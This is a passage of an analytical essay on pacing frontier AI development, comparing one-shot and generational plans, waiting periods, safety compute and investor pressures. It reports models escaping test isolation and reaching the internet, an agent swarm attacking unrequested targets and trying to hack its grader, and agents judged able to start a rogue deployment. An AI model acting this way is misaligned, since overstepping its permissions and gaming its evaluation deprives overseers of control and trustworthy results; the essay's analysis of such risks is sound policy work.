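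Anthropic does use models for alignment work. Its August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers, with a human comparison on only seven of the failures. The study is more direct evidence about safety labour than a count of merged code, though it was the developer's own. But somebody had already identified the target failures, and a large part of alignment work is finding failures nobody has thought of. Success on such targets also would not settle Carlsmith's worry about conceptual work.

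Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security is worth having under either plan, but the number of fixes is weak evidence of progress towards aligning a much stronger model.

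### A date for the automated researcher

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Superalignment also had a target date for an automated researcher, but that researcher was meant for alignment. The new one could do either kind of research, so meeting the deadline would not by itself make anything safer. That would depend on how much of the system's time OpenAI gives to alignment.

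No rival or regulator imposed OpenAI's deadline for building an automated researcher, but having announced it gives the company a reason to move labour towards meeting it. Alignment work that doesn't also make the researcher more capable is an obvious thing to postpone. Building the researcher doesn't require handing research over to it, since people could keep checking its work. If they can't check it fast enough, OpenAI will have to either leave an expensive system partly idle or check less.

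OpenAI's rivals may automate their research before March 2028. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Extending a curve that was near zero in February is an unreliable way to forecast, but if OpenAI's managers believed it, they would start to see March 2028 as late.

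### Fourteen days or ninety

A waiting period would temporarily forbid the most dangerous use of models kept inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit on "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

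Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment and may lengthen it later. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so in principle the new model spends those two weeks on such work, as it would in a one-shot plan.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a system that nobody can stop, so the waits would total 84 days. He thinks even this is generous, because six generations may be far too many and he assumes no progress happens during the waits.

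Progress does happen, since the older models keep working. Suppose the new model would make capability research *k* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *d* days then delays the research by *d*(1 − 1/*k*) days, because the company has done part of the work by the time the wait ends:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
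| A third faster | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each model is a third faster than the last, six 14-day waits add only 21 days of delay, a quarter of Häggström's figure. The delay could be even shorter if the company would have spent each wait testing the model anyway.

Amodei had already argued that even a short wait is useful because it stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation. The table partly supports this. A wait holds a developer back only slightly while models improve in small steps, but its effect grows as the steps get larger, which is when self-improvement would be most likely to run out of control. A wait also limits the number of generations a year, to at most 26 if each model has to wait 14 days before it can start on its successor, six if it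 has to wait 60 days and four if it has to wait 90.

At the present pace, though, a 14-day wait is too short to be much of a limit, because Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one or two months apart. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would often finish training before the previous one was free to do capability research, so the research would run on a model at least one generation old. That is close to the outsiders' reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy, in which the helper is always an older model.

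How much the wait improves safety depends on what the company does during it. If the company put all its computing into safety research and learned at Gan's fastest rate, the hazard would fall by about 10 per cent in 14 days and by half in 90. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Amodei's proposal requires a company to do this. It could leave the new model nearly idle, or sell access to it, while still using the previous model for capability research.

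The exemption for safety work is also difficult to apply, because the same research can improve both safety and capabilities. When OpenAI trained its models to remember instructions on long jobs, they stayed aligned for longer, and they presumably also became better at long jobs. A company could honestly call such work alignment, and if it were in a hurry, it could apply the label to a lot of other work too. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project qualifies, but it doesn't name anyone to check the 14 days or mention a log of the jobs that used the new model. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could check both fairly easily.

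Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei wants the longer wait only if competitors have to observe it too. Häggström argues that someone who thinks he may be on the way to destroying the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. In Gan's model, a lone developer's restraint reduces the risk, but by much less than a common rule would.

### When isolation fails

Holding a model back protects people only if the model stays contained. In 2026, test environments meant to be isolated failed at several companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic also had incidents during cybersecurity testing, which led it to raise its estimate of alignment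 risk.

METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents deployed inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge. METR did not claim that any had done so.

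These failures don't prove that nobody could contain a model for a design period. Security tests often encourage a model to attack something, and a company relying entirely on one contained system would presumably secure it better than it secures a routine test. But a model in a test needs only enough access to attempt the test, while a model designing its successor has to run experiments, read and change a large body of code, and use a lot of computing power for months. It could misuse any of those permissions, and taking them away would make it a worse researcher.

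Outsiders can also get in. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, when only selected organisations were supposed to be allowed to use it. A one-shot developer could avoid this particular risk by having no outside users, but it would still have to guard against its own staff and thieves.

A one-shot developer can tolerate waiting with a strong model instead of a weak one only if the model is contained. Gan assumes that a model in the laboratory is no safer than one on sale, which seemed too pessimistic when laboratory models were expected to be sealed off. The failures of 2026 make that assumption easier to defend, along with his advice to do more of the waiting early, while the model is still weak. A generational developer also needs containment while it keeps its best model in-house, but it can shorten that time by releasing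 the model or by holding off on training a stronger one. A one-shot developer that discovers a leak in the fourth month has to stop work and repair it while its lead shrinks.

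## Investors, revenue and the cost of waiting

A developer that waits still has to pay its staff and its computing bills. Investors have to cover these costs under the one-shot plan, perhaps for years, without knowing whether they will get anything back. Customers cover part of the costs under the generational plan, but they are paying for models that keep up with the competition, so a developer that skips a release may lose them.

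### Capital without a product

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the best test so far of whether investors will fund a one-shot plan. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. SSI promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (quoted in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The founders said their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure.

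Investors accepted these terms. SSI raised $1 billion in its first four months. It raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, with no revenue and no published research, according to the Chinese news report *Ilya新模型要来了？* (凤凰网, 2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested a further $5 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion. SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

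That is little money at the frontier of AI, though it is a lot for a company without a product. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes a contract under which Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing. All the money SSI has raised would cover that contract for about 11 weeks, so SSI can compete only if it needs far less computing than its rivals. Sutskever has some reason to hope it will. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that adding data and computing still helps but no longer brings leaps like those of the past decade, so progress again depends on new ideas.

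Patel also asked whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever saw a lot of merit in this because it keeps a company out of day-to-day market competition, but he gave two reasons SSI might change its plan. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people can see what it does. The first reason is partly about money, and the second is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. Sutskever also said that even a direct route would involve a gradual release.

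Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company planned to launch its first model in August 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported, without naming a source, that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. No launch seems to have followed by early December. Nvidia may be more patient than most investors, since Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's processors. That gives Nvidia little reason to hurry SSI into selling anything, though it has a reason to want SSI to spend quickly.

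SSI's investors have waited more than two years, but they have not yet had to make the hardest decision, which is whether to accept the company holding back a model it could sell immediately. They will face it once SSI has a model that can do expert alignment research and the contained design period can begin. As far as anyone outside knows, SSI doesn't have such a model yet.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

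A company with products could instead pay for a long safety project out of its revenue. OpenAI tried this with its Superalignment team. Fortune's sources said the team never got its promised 20 per cent of computing and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

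The pledge was weaker than it sounded. The 20 per cent applied to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year, the same amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. The pledge covered four years but set no schedule, so the company could have left most of the computing until the end. Nobody outside the company could check how much computing the team was getting.

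OpenAI could also have profited from every processor it gave the team by using it to serve customers or train its next model. SSI has no customers to serve, which is an advantage of its structure. But its managers could still move computing power from safety research to capability research, and outsiders would be even less likely to find out.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must publish a registration statement before it sells shares on an American stock exchange, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Because of this warning, anyone who buys the shares can't later claim to be surprised by a pause. The warning doesn't mean Anthropic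 expects this to happen, since companies list every risk they can think of in these documents.

Anthropic's other warnings are reasons to slow down. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that the company told investors its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards. An investor who took all of these warnings seriously would worry whether or not the company paused.

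Anthropic's finances are stronger than its $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that nearly all of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. It had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

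Anthropic also has compute commitments, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Besides the SpaceXAI contract, it has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. If the Amazon payments are spread evenly, the two contracts will cost about $4 billion a month, or around 70 per cent of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. Most customers pay for what they use and can cut back at any time, but many infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements.

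OpenAI has made even larger commitments relative to its revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. The commitments were about 70 times revenue, compared with 12 times for Anthropic a year later. OpenAI's revenue has grown since, so its ratio is probably lower now.

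The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI hoped to list its shares in the autumn at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. But in December, The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) still described Anthropic as the first pure AI company on the stock market. Until OpenAI lists, it has to raise money in private rounds. A company that needs another round soon has a strong reason to show progress before it.

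### The share price after the delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The sale raised $81 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Six days later the price fell as low as $73.85. On 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, the shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent in a day, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

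The market's reaction does not show that investors reward caution, or even support Tech Trenches' more modest conclusion that the market did not treat the delay as a cost. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the delay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen about 11 per cent on the previous trading day.

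Investors had other reasons to buy. They were speculating that November revenue had beaten expectations, and news was spreading that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some encryption methods. Technology shares also did well generally that day. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 per cent. Even if the delay alone had pushed the price down by 5 per cent, Anthropic's shares could still have finished the day well up.

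Investors could also take part of the delay into account before they bought, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October filing that it was postponing training by more than a month. The delay affected a model that was still far from release, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. Investors might react differently to an unexpected delay that left customers without a new model for several quarters.

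### What the corporate structure protects

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

If directors decided to wait and shareholders sued them for giving up profit, the duty would let them answer that the company's purpose required it. But it doesn't oblige them to wait, and a director who believed the world would be safer with Anthropic in the lead could use the same purpose to justify going faster. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can't sue to slow it down on those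 grounds.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares as long as enough of them stay. The founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over, though thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

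Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to make the founders release a model they considered unsafe, and the trust would find it almost as hard to stop them from releasing one. For now, the structure mostly protects the founders' judgement, whatever they decide. It does not protect them from lenders who want their money or customers who prefer a competitor's model, and the share price still influences employees, who own shares themselves.

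When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it gave up one of the protections it had in 2023, the cap on investors' returns. Its nonprofit foundation still appoints the board.

### Taking computing from customers or from research

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the computing from its customers or from its capability research. Gan compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). He starts with the full-speed developer from his model of the race, which uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, but here the remaining 45 per cent serves customers and the model counts their losses. The model's regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as far as possible without depriving customers of more than about two months' worth of service.

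If customers give up computing, they get less service now, but every new model arrives on time. If capability research gives it up, customers keep their present share and better models arrive later. Gan works out which is cheaper in four steps:

1. He finds the best fixed split when customers pay for everything. Safety research gets 14.8 per cent of the computing and customers keep 35.2 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent.
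2. He then moves a little more computing to safety. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the finish by about three days. This gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of danger, so it cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.
3. He compares what customers lose. A point taken directly from them costs 0.39 units of service. A point taken from capability research costs them 0.66 units if they would get all of that research's computing once development ended, because they now have to wait longer for it. If they could use none of it, the cost is only 0.37.
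4. He divides the benefit by the cost. For each unit of service lost, taking computing from customers cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.084. Taking it from capability research cuts it by 0.062 in the first case and 0.111 in the second.

Customers are therefore a cheaper source than capability research only if they have a lot to gain from an early finish. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 per cent after development ends, and nobody knows which side of it a real company would be on. Anthropic told investors that it can direct its computing to any use, but also that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to its needs.

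The better source of compute for safety work also depends on how large a share capability research already uses. The larger that share, the less capability research slows for each percentage point it loses. Above about 64 per cent, capability research is the better source however much customers would gain from an early finish. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 per cent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. On those figures, Anthropic should take the compute for extra safety work from capability research, unless free users account for a large part of the 73 per cent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025, so its best source may have changed within a year.

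At least for small sacrifices, the timing of safety work matters more than where its computing comes from. In Gan's best plan that takes computing only from customers, more than a third of all computing goes to safety at first, and the share falls to the usual 5 per cent by the middle of the capability scale. This lowers the risk to 51 per cent, with no delay and the same loss of service as the fixed split. Like an early pause, early safety work leaves more time to use the knowledge gained. Customers also lose less early on, because the models are weaker and there is less computing to share. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point, leaving it at about 50 per cent, which is still terrible.

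A developer could also choose a fixed safety share in advance. Gan calculates that not knowing how productive safety research will be raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points, compared with choosing the best fixed share once this is known. The increase is up to 5.9 points if the safety work might also speed up capability research. So the idea behind the Superalignment pledge was sound, as long as someone made sure the team got the computing power and used it for safety.

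Gan's model has no prices, but a company would also have to consider revenue. The fixed split cuts customers' computing by 22 per cent. If Anthropic's revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $3.7 billion a quarter. It could try to offset the loss by raising prices, since it says demand for its computing has usually exceeded supply. Gan cites estimates that raising the price of AI services by 1 per cent reduces demand by slightly more than 1 per cent, so the industry could sell a fifth less and earn almost as much. One company acting alone would do worse, because its customers could go to a rival. If it took the computing from capability research instead, it would lose no revenue until its next model was late.

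### Whether revenue buys time

Supporters of the generational plan can argue that revenue gives a company the freedom to be careful, and critics that a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills can't afford to wait. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of both claims.

If Anthropic released nothing new for nine months, the longest wait in Greenblatt's Plan C, and spent $5 billion a month more than it earned, the wait would cost $45 billion, about a third of the cash it held before the listing. The monthly loss is a pessimistic assumption, since it nearly equals Anthropic's whole monthly revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, the 17 months that Gan calculates as the minimum for the safety work would use two thirds of that cash. Anthropic therefore has enough money to wait, but nearly all of it came from investors rather than customers. Revenue helped mainly because it made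 investors willing to put in so much.

Those investors expect growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions an analysis that found the share price in early December made sense only if revenue reached roughly $1 trillion a year within a decade. From the third quarter's level, that requires growth of about 31 per cent a year for ten years. Anthropic's compute commitments also assume growth, since they are about six times the cash it held before the listing. Anthropic could survive a long wait but later be unable to pay for all the compute it had ordered on the assumption that it wouldn't wait.

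This problem is easier to prevent than to fix, because once a developer has signed for $800 billion of computing on fixed terms, every month of waiting makes the next payments harder to meet. Before it needs to slow down, the developer can negotiate contracts that let it postpone deliveries or resell computing, and set aside enough cash to last a stated number of months. It can also warn investors, as Anthropic has done.

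The developer's revenue during the wait also depends on how it uses its computing. If it stops capability research and gives the freed computing to customers, its revenue may even rise for a while, because it can sell more access to its existing models. This is the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposed rules and probably the easiest for investors to accept, but it supports the least safety work. In a one-shot plan, the computing goes to safety research instead, and the developer has to rely on its savings.

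Even that wait becomes expensive once a rival releases a better model. In the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, customers disliked some of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew, but its quarterly growth fell from about 147 per cent to 47 per cent. A company can evidently fall somewhat behind for a few months without losing its business. But Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout that quarter, and its customers might be less loyal after nine months without one.

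## Promises to stop, the pauses of 2026 and common rules

A company with enough money to wait may still decide against waiting. Its leaders can make that decision harder by publicly promising to stop under certain conditions before the pressure builds. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work several times later that year anyway, and by the end of November the heads of both companies were asking for rules or standards that would apply to everyone.

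### What the companies had promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and the company would have to stop if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

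Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Instead, the company publishes a roadmap of the safeguards it wants to build, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main parts, including an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

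*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. First, if Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to be less than frank about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

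Gan's model of the race only partly supports the argument about competition. When just one of his three developers holds back, the risk still falls, but by only about a quarter as much as under a common rule. However, the model's developers are all equally careful, while Anthropic argues that those left in front would be less careful. Nobody has measured how much less. The argument about incentives is harder to answer, because a company will tend to read borderline test results in its own favour if an unfavourable reading would delay it by months. The new policy addresses this by making the test results matter less.

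Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change, which he led. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people nevertheless thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for announcing the change in advance, but thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on and so made later coordination between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky's defence is fair to Anthropic, but it also means that the original promise offered little protection in a race, because Anthropic could drop it as soon as rivals refused to make a similar one.

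OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has an escape clause. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer produces a system with high-risk capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

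The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't stop standards from falling. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, as long as it thought the extra risk was small. If other developers had the same clause, they could all settle at 4, and then at 3 if the rival dropped to 2. OpenAI would also have trouble confirming what a rival had done. In November 2026 it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

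More recent promises have no thresholds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice the problem and then stop. A company can set a threshold badly or skew the tests, but outsiders can at least hold it to a threshold it has stated.

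### Five pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that its next flagship model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

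On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, and many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people would have to wait "as long as it takes". The largest run restarted ten days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

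OpenAI stopped work again later in September. At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation.

Anthropic's main pause is in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed this stage for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it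 isn't satisfied with its security by January.

| Pause | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued | Whose account it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's cybersecurity skills | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run | Training for release, the largest run, many Astra and cybersecurity jobs | Sales and other research | OpenAI's |
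| Anthropic, August | Models got into real computer systems during tests | Several weeks | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Releases, including Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Anthropic's, partly in its filing to investors |
| OpenAI, September | An internal model gained unauthorised internet access | No end date when OpenAI announced it | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | OpenAI's |
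| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite | Public release | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol | The Wall Street Journal's |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next frontier model; general release of new advanced models | Smaller research projects; sales of existing models | Anthropic's |

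Anthropic's filing, published on 26 October, mentions a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model. This is probably the six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, since Anthropic said both were meant to protect the model's weights from theft. The run was originally due to start in November, so the filing may have described a delay that Anthropic had already decided on but that had not yet begun.

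The delay in the filing may not be the same as Amodei's. NDTV describes it as a pause that had already happened and mentions only theft as the reason, whereas Amodei also wants better alignment. If there were two delays, they would total more than ten weeks.

### Causes, rivals and length

Three of the five pauses began after a model had accessed systems it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI's August pause was also partly a precaution, since nobody had yet used Astra for an attack. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a release gate working, because internal tests found the problem before customers had the model.

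Anthropic's latest delay is the only one not triggered by a particular incident or test result, but it followed a summer of incidents at both companies, and Amodei had named the attack on Hugging Face in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies that stop only after an incident are relying on surviving the first serious one. Incidents were survivable in 2026, and the generational plan assumes that they will remain so for a while. A one-shot developer can't rely on this during the contained design period, when its model is far more capable.

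No rival visibly slowed down in response to any of these pauses. After OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. On 18 November, during Anthropic's delay, Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google said Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents, but Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, called the improvement over Google's Carbon model small. Neon is therefore not evidence that Google used the time to get far ahead.

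Releases are a poor guide to how fast a company is training, since a rival that stopped training in October could have kept launching models for weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, but OpenAI said it didn't know what standards its rivals were following, so it can hardly have been rewarding their restraint, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

None of the pauses in training is known to have come close to the length a one-shot plan needs. Greenblatt's Plan C starts at two months, and Gan's minimum for the safety work is 17 months. If Anthropic used all its computing for safety research for six weeks and learned at Gan's fastest rate, it would cut the hazard of later models by about 28 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent if it used the usual 5 per cent of its computing. Both cuts are far short of the 57-fold reduction required for Gan's final model.

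Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. It would take almost nine six-week delays to add up to a year. Mathur reports that Amodei still considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

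Anthropic held Mythos back for longer, but only from customers.

Changes that outlast a pause may matter more than the pause itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. If that applied to everything the company ran, a year of monitoring would use as much computing as a complete ten-week stop would leave unused. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security.

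### A letter and five principles

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development. This is a modest request, since a government could build those tools and never use them. The AI Futures Project argues that starting with domestic rules may be better, because they don't depend on a foreign government.

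Even domestic rules could arrive too late. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that the Dodd-Frank Act took about 15 months to pass after the financial crisis, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after the collapse of Enron. A new agency then needs money and staff, and another 12 to 24 months to consult on detailed rules. The reader expects the whole process to take four to six years, so if it had started at the end of 2026, companies would face an enforceable rule between 2030 and 2032. By then, on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI may already have fully automated software engineering.

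Congress could save some of that time by writing a simple limit, such as a fixed waiting period, into the law itself.

Amodei's November essay proposes that federal law rest on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it. They report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. A regulator can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
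3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with about the same access as an employee.
4. A waiting period keeps new models from going straight to work on their successors.
5. The law slows the most powerful models directly. It could cap the computing that companies spend on capability research, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability until adequate safeguards are in place. Amodei prefers the ban on models without safeguards, with an agency setting the thresholds.

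In June, Anthropic had asked Congress only for mandatory testing and the power to block or delay deployment, according to Quartz (2026). Extending the rules to training and internal use makes a big difference to a one-shot plan, because its developer never releases the contained model and a law about releases would not apply to it.

thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write the requirement so that a company determined to game it would fail. Anthropic itself wrote one document to comply with SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, alongside the policy it actually follows. Tests have a similar weakness. The large companies already test their models before release, so a law adds something only if a bad result has consequences. The regulator's power to block a training run would provide them, but it also makes the regulator's mistakes expensive. If the agency sets a threshold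 too high, the rule does nothing until the danger has arrived. If it sets the threshold too low, companies lose months of progress on models that were never dangerous, and may lose patience with the rule as well.

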